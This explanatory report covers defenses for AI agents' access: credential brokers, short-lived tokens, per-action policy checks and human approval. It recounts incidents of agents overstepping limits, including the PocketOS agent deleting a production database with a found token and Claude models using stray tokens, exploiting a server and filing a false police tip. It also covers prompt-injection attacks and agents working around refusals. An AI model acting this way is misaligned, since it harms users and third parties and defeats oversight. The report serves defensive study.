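If a company revokes a stolen one-hour token ten seconds after issuing it, but the service caches approvals for five minutes, the thief may have almost five more minutes of access. With a 60-second token, the thief has at most 50 seconds, provided the service still checks the expiry time. Hartman therefore makes very short lifetimes his main defense. For services whose revocation is unreliable, he uses the proxy because it can refuse the next request. He accepts that some delay will always remain when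 an agent holds a token for a service that caches approvals.

Short lifetimes make long jobs harder. An agent that used one service continuously for eight hours would need 480 one-minute tokens. A 20-minute data transfer might fail partway through if the service checks the token again. Hartman doesn't allow renewal, so the agent would have to request a new token during the transfer.

### What a capable agent can do with a limited token

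Anthropic objected that narrow scopes assume limits on what Claude can do with a token. It was specifically concerned about a danger in its original design, where a token that seemed limited could lead to much wider access because an attacker who obtained the tokens in the sandbox could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

An agent with a narrowly scoped token can still gain broader access. If its token can only edit files in one code repository, but a pipeline runs those files with the production password, the agent can reach production through its edits. If its token can only read support tickets, it may find a key that a customer pasted into one. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit software flaws or find forgotten credentials. A more capable agent will find more of these routes, so a scope that was adequate for last year's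 model may not be adequate now.

The best reply is that a company can misjudge what an agent should be allowed to do just as easily when a proxy hides the token. The agent can still make any request that the proxy will forward, so it could edit the same repository and trigger the same pipeline. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* argues for brokers but concedes this, describing the remaining worst case as a call "your scope already limits".

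Anthropic's later work suggests that it sees the two approaches as compatible. Its Managed Agents service now issues short-lived identity grants from the same vault that keeps credentials out of the sandbox, and Anthropic told Pogorelec's readers that each agent can be "given only the access required". Where a service supports narrow tokens, combining them with a proxy is safer than using either alone. The company deploying the agent still has to choose each token's scope based on what a skilled attacker could reach with it, including through other programs that trust the agent's work, and reassess those scopes when it switches to a stronger model.

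## The case for checking every action

An agent whose token allows it to edit orders can correct one address or erase every address in the shop. This is true even if the token is hidden from the agent or expires after a minute. Supporters of action-level authorization therefore want software outside the model to check each command or tool call before it runs.

Delinea's *Credential brokering vs. runtime authorization* (September 2026) uses this argument against brokers. Its example is PocketOS, the Railway customer whose agent deleted a production database with a token it had found. The token was valid, so nothing stopped the request. Delinea thinks brokers have the same gap, because they make every decision before the first command and "nothing watches what the agent does once it's in". It suggests that buyers try to deny one tool call during a live session without ending the session. According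 to Delinea, a broker can only allow the whole session or end it.

Delinea sells the alternative, which it calls runtime authorization. It acquired the technology by buying StrongDM, an access-management company (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Delinea's claim about brokers is only partly right.

### What brokers can check

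Infisical's Agent Vault can check each ordinary web request separately. An administrator can limit each service to certain HTTP methods and to paths with a given beginning, so the broker could refuse a request to delete a GitHub repository and then forward a request to read one. It also logs the method, host, path and outcome of every request, and links them to the person or machine identity that started the agent. For these requests, Agent Vault contradicts Delinea's claim, in its comparison table, that brokers record only the connection and attribute activity to a shared service account.

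But a request's method and path often reveal little about the action. A program using a GraphQL API typically sends every request to the same address and describes what it wants in the body. The *Policy Reference* for agentsh, a tool that restricts agents, warns that path-based rules can't distinguish between such operations. Calls to a web-based MCP server are similar, since the tool's name is in the body. A broker that injects credentials has already decrypted the body and could read it, but someone would have to write rules for each service's format.

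Delinea's criticism is more accurate for databases and SSH. When an agent uses Infisical's gateway to reach a database, the company's approval rules apply at the start of the session, and the gateway records the session. Infisical doesn't describe a check on each SQL statement. Recording a session doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a table, though it helps investigators find out who did it.

A broker can also check statements if it can parse the database's language. Deno's *Claw Patrol* describes an open-source gateway that does this as well as brokering credentials. Deno, which makes tools for JavaScript developers, has agents that investigate alerts, query logs and roll back bad deployments. It wanted them to be able to read a production database around the clock but not delete a table. Its gateway holds the real credentials and swaps them in for placeholders, as Agent Vault does. It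 also parses each SQL statement and can match rules against the operation type, tables and functions. For Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers, the rules can cover the action and the kind of resource. Deno says that other credential-injecting proxies, including Agent Vault, match only on the HTTP method and address. Claw Patrol is still alpha software, but it shows that a company can combine brokering with action-level authorization.

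SSH is the hardest to check because a short command can start a long program. If an agent runs `python3 setup.py` on a server, a gateway can't determine from the command what the script will do.

### A rule at work

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that looks up orders. In an invented rule format, the shop might write:

```
1. deletes, drops or empties any table         -> refuse
2. reads only "orders", at most 500 rows       -> allow
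3. reads only "orders", more rows or no limit  -> ask an engineer
4. anything else                               -> refuse
```

The gateway applies the first rule that fits:

| SQL statement | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 1042 LIMIT 1` | Allowed (rule 2) |
| `SELECT * FROM orders` | Waits for an engineer (rule 3) |
| `SELECT email FROM customers LIMIT 5` | Refused (rule 4) |
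| `WITH d AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM d` | Refused (rule 1) |

The last statement begins with `WITH` and ends with a read, but it deletes every order. A filter that checked only the first word would miss the deletion. hoop.dev, which makes a similar gateway, classifies a statement by its worst effect, so it would treat this one as a deletion. A filter that searched for dangerous words would wrongly flag `SELECT 'DROP TABLE customers'`, which only returns text. hoop.dev correctly treats it as a read.

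A database account that can read only `orders` would enforce much of this without a gateway, but the database wouldn't normally pause a large export for an engineer to approve.

The third rule is also easy to get around. An agent could copy 100,000 orders in 200 queries of 500 rows each, and the gateway would allow them all under rule 2. To prevent this, the gateway would have to keep a running total for each agent. A `SELECT` statement can also change data by calling a stored function, so the rules need to limit functions as well.

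### Why the check has to be outside the model

Telling a model to ask before acting doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox despite that instruction and continued when she told it to stop. Injected text can also override the instruction. Deno also can't rewrite most of the agents it runs to behave differently, because they are other companies' software, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

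As with a credential broker, the agent must not be able to bypass the check. Deno sends its agents' traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the gateway, which can reach private networks that the agents' machines can't.

An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with a different approach and couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A rule against deleting orders through the database therefore does little good if the agent can delete them through the shop's web API.

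### Dantuluri and Sundi's study

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a strict standard for agent systems. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must not exceed the authority someone gave it. It also must not be able to use a stolen credential from another machine, and it must leave a record showing who was responsible. Dantuluri and Sundi both work at VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents.

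They consider four threats. Two are the confused deputy and token theft. The third is privilege escalation, in which injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task. The fourth is a compromised sub-agent, in which an attacker takes over a helper agent that has more access than its job needs.

From these they derive eight requirements, and they rate how far MCP's authorization rules meet each one by default:

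| Requirement | Threats it addresses | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each agent's authority back to a person | Confused deputy, sub-agent | Partly |
| Only narrow authority when passing it on | Confused deputy, escalation, sub-agent | No |
| Tie each token to the program that received it | Token theft | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Token theft, escalation | Yes |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | Token theft | Partly |
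| Make revocation take effect promptly everywhere | Confused deputy, sub-agent | Partly |
| Keep a complete record that resists tampering | All, by aiding investigation | No |
| Decide what to allow outside the model | All | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi regard the last requirement as the most important, because a hijacked model that controls access can grant it. Their ratings for MCP are matters of judgment. In a second table, which compares nine standards, they say that MCP doesn't cover key replacement or revocation and only partly covers record-keeping, which contradicts their first table on all three. None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements alone.

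The paper examined four widely used frameworks: MCP, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents, by replacing the model with a script and observing whether LangGraph would carry out forbidden tool calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen, it inspected the code that runs tools, and it judged MCP only from its specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and prevented none of the four threats. MCP partly prevented token theft, because each token works only with one server.

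A script is a reasonable substitute for a model here, since the question is whether the framework would stop a bad call. The test does not measure how often a real model would make one. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so their result is best read as a warning to developers who assume that a framework includes one.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker in about 160 lines of Python. Each agent has its own workload identity and receives a token whose permissions, like a macaroon's, the holder can narrow but not expand. The broker checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model. It stopped all four threats, whereas an unprotected system they wrote for comparison stopped none.

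The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as forging a token, removing a restriction or using a token after its parent had been revoked. In a further test, as expected, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's stolen token. The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but this test mainly checks for programming mistakes, because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible.

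One test of how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do used 2,000 random scenarios in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. With an ordinary shared token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100, whereas with the broker it could take exactly the actions its task required, an average of 1.5. This follows from the design, since a sub-agent with permission for one or two actions can take only those. A real company would find it much harder to work out in advance which actions a task needs.

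Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so the check adds almost no delay. Getting the request to a broker takes longer. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a policy checker built mainly at Google, reports roughly 15 to 45 milliseconds for intercepting and logging a tool call and less than one millisecond for checking fixed rules.

Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released their broker or connected it to any of the frameworks, and they leave testing it with a live model to future work. Their company's product, LLM Shield, applies the same principles with different components, so the broker's results don't show how well LLM Shield works.

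### Harmful actions inside the permitted task

Their broker can stop a confused deputy from acting outside the agent's grant, but the deputy may still do damage within it. If an agent is allowed to refund order 1042, and injected text changes the refund from $40 to $400, the broker will allow the larger refund unless the grant also limits the amount. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly concludes that agents can stay within their permissions while going beyond their task.

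Better rules narrow this gap because they depend on what has already happened. In airline booking examples from *LEANGUARD* (2026), a rule can stop an agent from canceling a flight that has already left, or from canceling any flight before looking up its details.

Tiffany and colleagues go further and have a language model write a new policy for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so injected text in an email or web page can't influence it. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy requires the agent to read the transaction history first. The policy then lets the agent pay only a sender in that history, and only an amount that appears there. A fixed rule would have to either allow payments in general or forbid them.

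They tested this on two sets of tasks under the harsh assumption that an attacker already controls the agent and can attempt any tool call. On AgentDojo, which has short office and banking tasks, the policies blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of allowed tools. With a policy in place, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than it did without one.

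On Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer, the policies blocked 65% of 212 attacks and a list of tools blocked 32%. The share of tasks completed fell by less than four percentage points. Toolathlon is probably the better guide to production, because the attackers there abuse tools that the task needs. An agent that deploys code, for example, needs the deployment tool.

Attacks that depended on the meaning of the content made up 82% of the successes on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants the agent to change a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent uses the right tool to write to the right file, so a rule about tools and files would not block the attack. Tiffany and colleagues can have a second model judge the content, but they count such attacks as successes because injected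 text might fool that model too. The AgentDojo figure slightly overstates the danger, since over a third of the successes there came from a goal that only required the agent to output a particular sentence.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, take the opposite approach and turn a company's written policy into one fixed set of rules. They compared it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Progent, an earlier system that generates a policy for each request:

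| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

NOMOS lets an agent pay only people the user named or people in the account's history. This stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The share of tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. Yu and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1.

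The zero also leaves out some harm. In 8 of 288 attacks, the policy allowed the agent to send the injected payment to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark didn't count these as successes because the attacker got nothing, but the user would still have lost the money.

Reported losses are similarly small for other recent systems. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs, and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by no more than three percentage points across eight benchmarks.

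These results may not carry over to agents that work mainly through a command line. Tiffany and colleagues warn that rules work best with narrow tools, such as one that takes a recipient and an amount. A tool that runs any Python program can do almost anything, and it is hard to write a rule that predicts what a given program will do. They therefore removed that tool from the Toolathlon tests and required their policies to restrict terminal commands. Engineers often want an agent that repairs servers to be able to run both Python programs and terminal commands.

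### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Someone has to write the rules and update them whenever the company's systems change. If the shop renames its `orders` table, the support agent stops working until someone updates the rules. Some systems, such as hoop.dev, allow any operation the rules don't mention, including ones nobody thought of. Refusing those operations by default is safer but interrupts more legitimate work.

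Language models can turn a written policy into rules, but they make mistakes that a person might not notice. When Yu and colleagues had a model do this, 37% of the rules it proposed for an airline's customer service policy had structural defects, as did 13% of those for a retailer's policy. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before taking any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that did the authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone.

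Yu and colleagues catch many such defects by comparing the rules with the tools' descriptions, without using another model. They also replay old conversations to see which legitimate actions the new rules would have refused. In an earlier trial, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in conversations where the agent had succeeded. A company could replay its own logs in the same way before turning on a new rule. This is especially useful for a product like hoop.dev's, which has no observe-only mode and enforces a rule as soon as the program starts.

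Writing a new policy for each task avoids much of this upkeep but makes the agent slower. On the full Toolathlon set, Tiffany and colleagues' system spent an average of 148 seconds per task writing the policy. The average task took 679 seconds in total, compared with 548 without a policy. A vague request also produces a loose policy, so if a user writes "handle my inbox", the policy will allow nearly anything the agent does with email.

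Rules also tend to broaden as people tire of interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed every use of Python or a similar interpreter, which is almost the same as allowing any command.

### Human approval and fatigue

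Companies can send the cases that rules can't settle to a person. Hartman's draft sorts an agent's requests for credentials into three tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorized in advance and normal for this agent | Automatic, in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderately risky or unusual | A person responds to a notification; no answer within five minutes means refusal |
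| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrator-level | A person approves using a stronger login, such as a physical security key |

Hartman wants each request to go to someone who knows what the agent is for, such as its owner, rather than to a general queue. Outside working hours, the request could go to the on-call engineer.

In the minting model that Hartman prefers, however, the person approves a token rather than an action. An engineer who approves a one-minute token for editing orders has approved every edit the agent makes in that minute. With action-level authorization, the engineer would review each edit, which is more precise but requires many more decisions.

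People make those decisions badly when there are a lot of them. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

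The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers with a live database at stake might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that caught 89% of the same commands. That check is itself an AI model, and 89% is below the 95% that Willison calls a failing grade. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

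Prompts may also leave out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Yan tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their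 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. Eighteen decisions are too few to show what happens to someone who reviews agents all day, but the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough.

The workload grows quickly with the number of agents. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company has 50 agents that each make 500 calls a day. Its rules send 4% of those calls to a person, who spends 30 seconds on each:

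50 × 500 × 0.04 = 1,000 reviews a day

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes

That is more than a full working day without a break. The reviewer would also reach the 50th prompt in 25 minutes, and after that point Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make, imposing breaks after a run of approvals, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious to test whether the reviewer is paying attention. He accepts that none of this fully solves the problem. A forced break could also delay an urgent repair during an outage.

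Sending people fewer cases can be safer than sending them all, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), because each review uses up some of the reviewer's attention. But it isn't obvious which cases to send. Reviewers in that study agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

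If the company in the illustration cut its escalation rate from 4% to 0.4%, it would have 100 reviews a day, or 50 minutes of work. It could do this partly by refusing some actions outright, such as deleting a table, and having the agent propose them as code changes instead. People may pay more attention to such proposals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command, although some of those rejections are probably because users prefer a different approach, not because they are worried about safety.

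## Whether the main danger is stolen secrets or misused access

Hiding a secret mainly protects a company against theft, while checking each action protects it against misuse of access the agent already has. Which matters more depends on which failure does more harm. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian, a secret-detection vendor, warned of both in December 2026. His sponsored article in Help Net Security, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), is about theft. Three days later, McDaniel pointed out in *AI Insider Threat* (2026) that the standard US definitions of an insider threat depend on a person's access, not their intent. By those definitions, a helpful agent that deletes a database by mistake is also an insider threat.

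The best-known agent incident fits neither description neatly. Nobody stole a secret, but nobody had meant to give the agent the access it used.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how he lost the company's production database. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume.

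For that it needed a token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it could also delete production data. The agent then sent one request, which in simplified form looked like this:

```
POST /graphql/v2 HTTP/1.1
Host: backboard.railway.app
Authorization: Bearer (the domain token)

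volumeDelete (the production volume)
```

The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API didn't require confirmation. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

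The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane says it was a Friday, one day after an announcement that Railway made on April 23. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also gives April 24. A press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

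More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it later did. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 message announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer got everything back. He explains that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane first feared, although his customers had to work with incomplete records for days.

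Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower ones and that this token covered the whole account, though he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tried creating a token and found that the narrowest kind covers a single environment but permits anything within it. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, even Railway's narrowest token could have deleted the production database. Railway did have scopes, contrary to Crane's claim, but none limited to a task like changing a domain.

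Railway's account confirms the request, the token and the token's scope. Much of the rest comes from Crane, including what the agent was working on and what instructions it had. He had already contacted lawyers and had a reason to emphasize Railway's and Cursor's mistakes. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS for leaving a key in a file and relying on one company for both its database and its recent backups.

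It is even less certain why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a language model can't report its own reasoning and was only producing plausible text from its context, which included the rules. The reply is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted, but better evidence that it had been given rules against destructive commands and that the rules didn't stop it.

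### What a broker would have changed

Suppose PocketOS had kept the token only in a credential broker that allowed requests to Railway from the company's domain script but not from the coding agent. The agent would have searched the files and found at most a placeholder. If it had sent the deletion request anyway, the database would have survived, because the broker would have either refused the request or forwarded it without the token, in which case Railway would have rejected it.

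This assumes no other copy of the token was on the machine. PocketOS would also have had to change its domain script to use the broker, since the token was there for that script.

Suppose PocketOS had wanted the agent to manage domains, and had given it access through the broker with the same account-wide token. The agent would have sent the deletion request without ever seeing the token, the broker would have added the token, and Railway would have deleted the volume just as quickly. A rule based on the request's method and path wouldn't have stopped this, because Railway uses a GraphQL API, where only the request body distinguishes adding a domain from deleting a volume.

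The broker protects the database in the first case because it gives the agent no route to Railway. Hiding the token matters because the agent could otherwise use it to bypass the broker.

A short-lived token would probably have prevented the deletion too, because a token left over from earlier domain work would have expired before the agent found it. But it wouldn't have helped if the agent could request a new token with the same scope.

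An action check would have worked only if the agent couldn't avoid it. According to The Daily WTF, Cursor asks for approval before an agent uses another company's tools, unless the user has turned that off. This agent wrote its own web request instead of using a Railway tool. A check at Railway's end would have caught the request whatever program sent it, so Railway's later decision to delay all deletions by 48 hours is a sound fix.

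PocketOS had tried to restrict the agent by having it work in staging, but the agent could read a file containing a key to production. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. His claim that an agent therefore can't "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one with a command line can bypass the MCP server if it finds a stray token.

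### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had behaved in similar ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behavior into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-browsing tool.

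Two of the cases involved credentials that Claude found for itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's online property map and used them to contact the server behind the map. In the other case, a researcher was using the model for a statistics project when the model obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the usual fee.

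The agency appears to have been in Georgia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) describes a matching case, in which an old version of a state website gave any visitor a token. Claude used one to download vote totals. Anthropic says nobody asked Claude to do this, and that Claude didn't open individual voter records or change any votes.

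As at PocketOS, the agent ran into an obstacle and used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. But these tokens belonged to other organizations, so Anthropic couldn't have hidden them in its own broker. Anthropic could have blocked Claude from contacting those servers, which some brokers can do, but an ordinary firewall can do this too.

One of the other cases involved no credential. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, so it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran commands there. Keeping credentials secret through a broker or making tokens expire can't prevent this kind of break-in, because the agent doesn't log in.

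The case that attracted the most attention was a misuse of permitted access. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip through its public form. The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them.

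Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. It says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, though it is judging its own product. It has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built a filter that blocked every case in the report when tested. Blocking those cases is a useful minimum, but the filter was built after they happened, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

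### Other thefts, leaks and deletions

An attacker can also use prompt injection to steal a secret through an agent. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had an AI agent sort the problem reports users filed on GitHub. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions hidden in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code, which could expose the token Cline used to publish new versions. About a week later, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorized version of Cline.

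Agents can expose secrets without any attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file while reviewing code. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. As with PocketOS, part of the account comes from the assistant's own admission. If a broker had held the real passwords, the variables would have contained only placeholders.

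In some of the worst deletions, the agent already had access and didn't need to find a stray key. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his production database although he had told it to make no changes. Replit had given the agent access to that database as part of its normal service. Grigorev's agent likewise had working credentials for the infrastructure it destroyed with Terraform.

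### Which defenses would have worked

The table gives a judgment on whether each defense would have prevented each incident. It also includes Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that hid malware in JavaScript packages and stole secrets from the machines that installed them.

| Incident | Failure | Secret kept in a broker | Short-lived token | Check on every action | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
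| Cline's publishing token | Theft | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | Yes, if the sorting agent couldn't run commands |
| Shai-Hulud 2 | Theft | Yes, for secrets held only there | For most secrets | No, the malware wasn't an agent | No |
| Passwords leaked in a code review | Exposure, which can lead to theft | Yes | Would limit the harm | Perhaps | Yes, if the computer held no live passwords |
| PocketOS | Use of a found secret | Yes, if the agent had no route to Railway | Probably | Yes, if it covered direct web requests | Yes, if production keys were out of reach |
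| Property map and Georgia dashboard | Use of a found secret | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| University server | Break-in without a credential | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Grigorev and Lemkin | Misuse of granted access | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| False police tip | Misuse of granted access | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Keeping secrets in a broker helps with the thefts and with PocketOS, but not with misuse of granted access. Short-lived tokens do about as well in these cases, though a faster thief would have used them before they expired.

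Action checks look better here than they would in practice, because the right rule is easy to write after an incident. Anthropic had thought about what Claude shouldn't do on strangers' websites and still left out forms. Restricted access would have prevented almost all of the incidents, but partly by preventing the agents from doing their intended work. Grigorev wanted his agent to change live infrastructure, which it couldn't have done without access to it.

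PocketOS also shows why choosing between theft and misuse can mislead a company. Malware could steal any key that an agent could find in a file, so removing the key protects against both. Stray keys are also easier to deal with than misuse of granted access, since no agent's work depends on them.

### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian scans new code on public GitHub and publishes the largest regular count of exposed secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Some of GitGuardian's detectors recognize the format of a particular company's keys, and others look for random-looking text in a context that suggests a password. For many services, it also tests whether a key still works.

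GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming totals. Its own data show that leaked secrets rose by about 34% while public commits grew by about 43% in the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The company also added 105 detectors in 2025, so part of the increase may come from better detection.

Of the 24,008 secrets GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may also have worked, because GitGuardian can't test many types of secret.

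GitGuardian also puts the 2025 leak rate at 3.2% for commits that Claude Code helped write and 1.5% for all public commits. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than a peak of 3.1%. The decline is still good evidence against assuming that agents will always leak more than people do. GitGuardian also stresses that a developer decides what goes into each commit.

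When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approval in a settings file, which can include a password from the command. If the developer then publishes the project folder, the password is published too. In a more recent count, the security company Apiiro searched public repositories for such files. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and keys for remote servers.

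InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) divides the same study's findings into 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 in older versions of files, shared settings and saved conversations. These add up to 2,282, so the two reports must count somewhat differently. Apiiro, like GitGuardian, sells security products. Either total is tiny beside 28.65 million, but the study shows that an approval prompt meant to make an agent safer can itself create a leak.

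Most agents work in private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An agent that searches a company's private code for a key therefore has a good chance of finding one.

GitGuardian analyzed data that Shai-Hulud 2 stole from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a company that moves a key into a broker may have seven more copies to delete. The share of machines holding more than ten secrets is about 30% in the text of GitGuardian's report but 44% in the chart on its summary page. The machines aren't a random sample, because all of them had installed an infected package and most were automated build servers rather than developers' own computers.

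The malware also didn't search the folders where agents keep their memory. Those folders may hold more secrets, since agent software often stores keys carelessly. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how some MCP software leaves credentials in unencrypted files at predictable locations, where malware or other users of the machine can read them.

Companies are slow to cancel the keys they leak. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked. That supports McDaniel's concern about agents that hunt for leaked keys, because an attacker who finds one may have years to use it. But all these figures count exposed secrets, and don't measure how many were stolen or how much damage the thefts caused.

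### Why publicized incidents can't give rates

Counting news stories won't show whether theft or misuse is more common, because the stories don't include the total needed to calculate a rate, such as the number of agent sessions with access to production.

Publicity also depends on who tells the story. PocketOS became famous because its founder wrote a vivid post naming three well-known companies. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked for help on the company's support forum, where a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). That loss didn't make the news, though it may have been just as serious for the customer.

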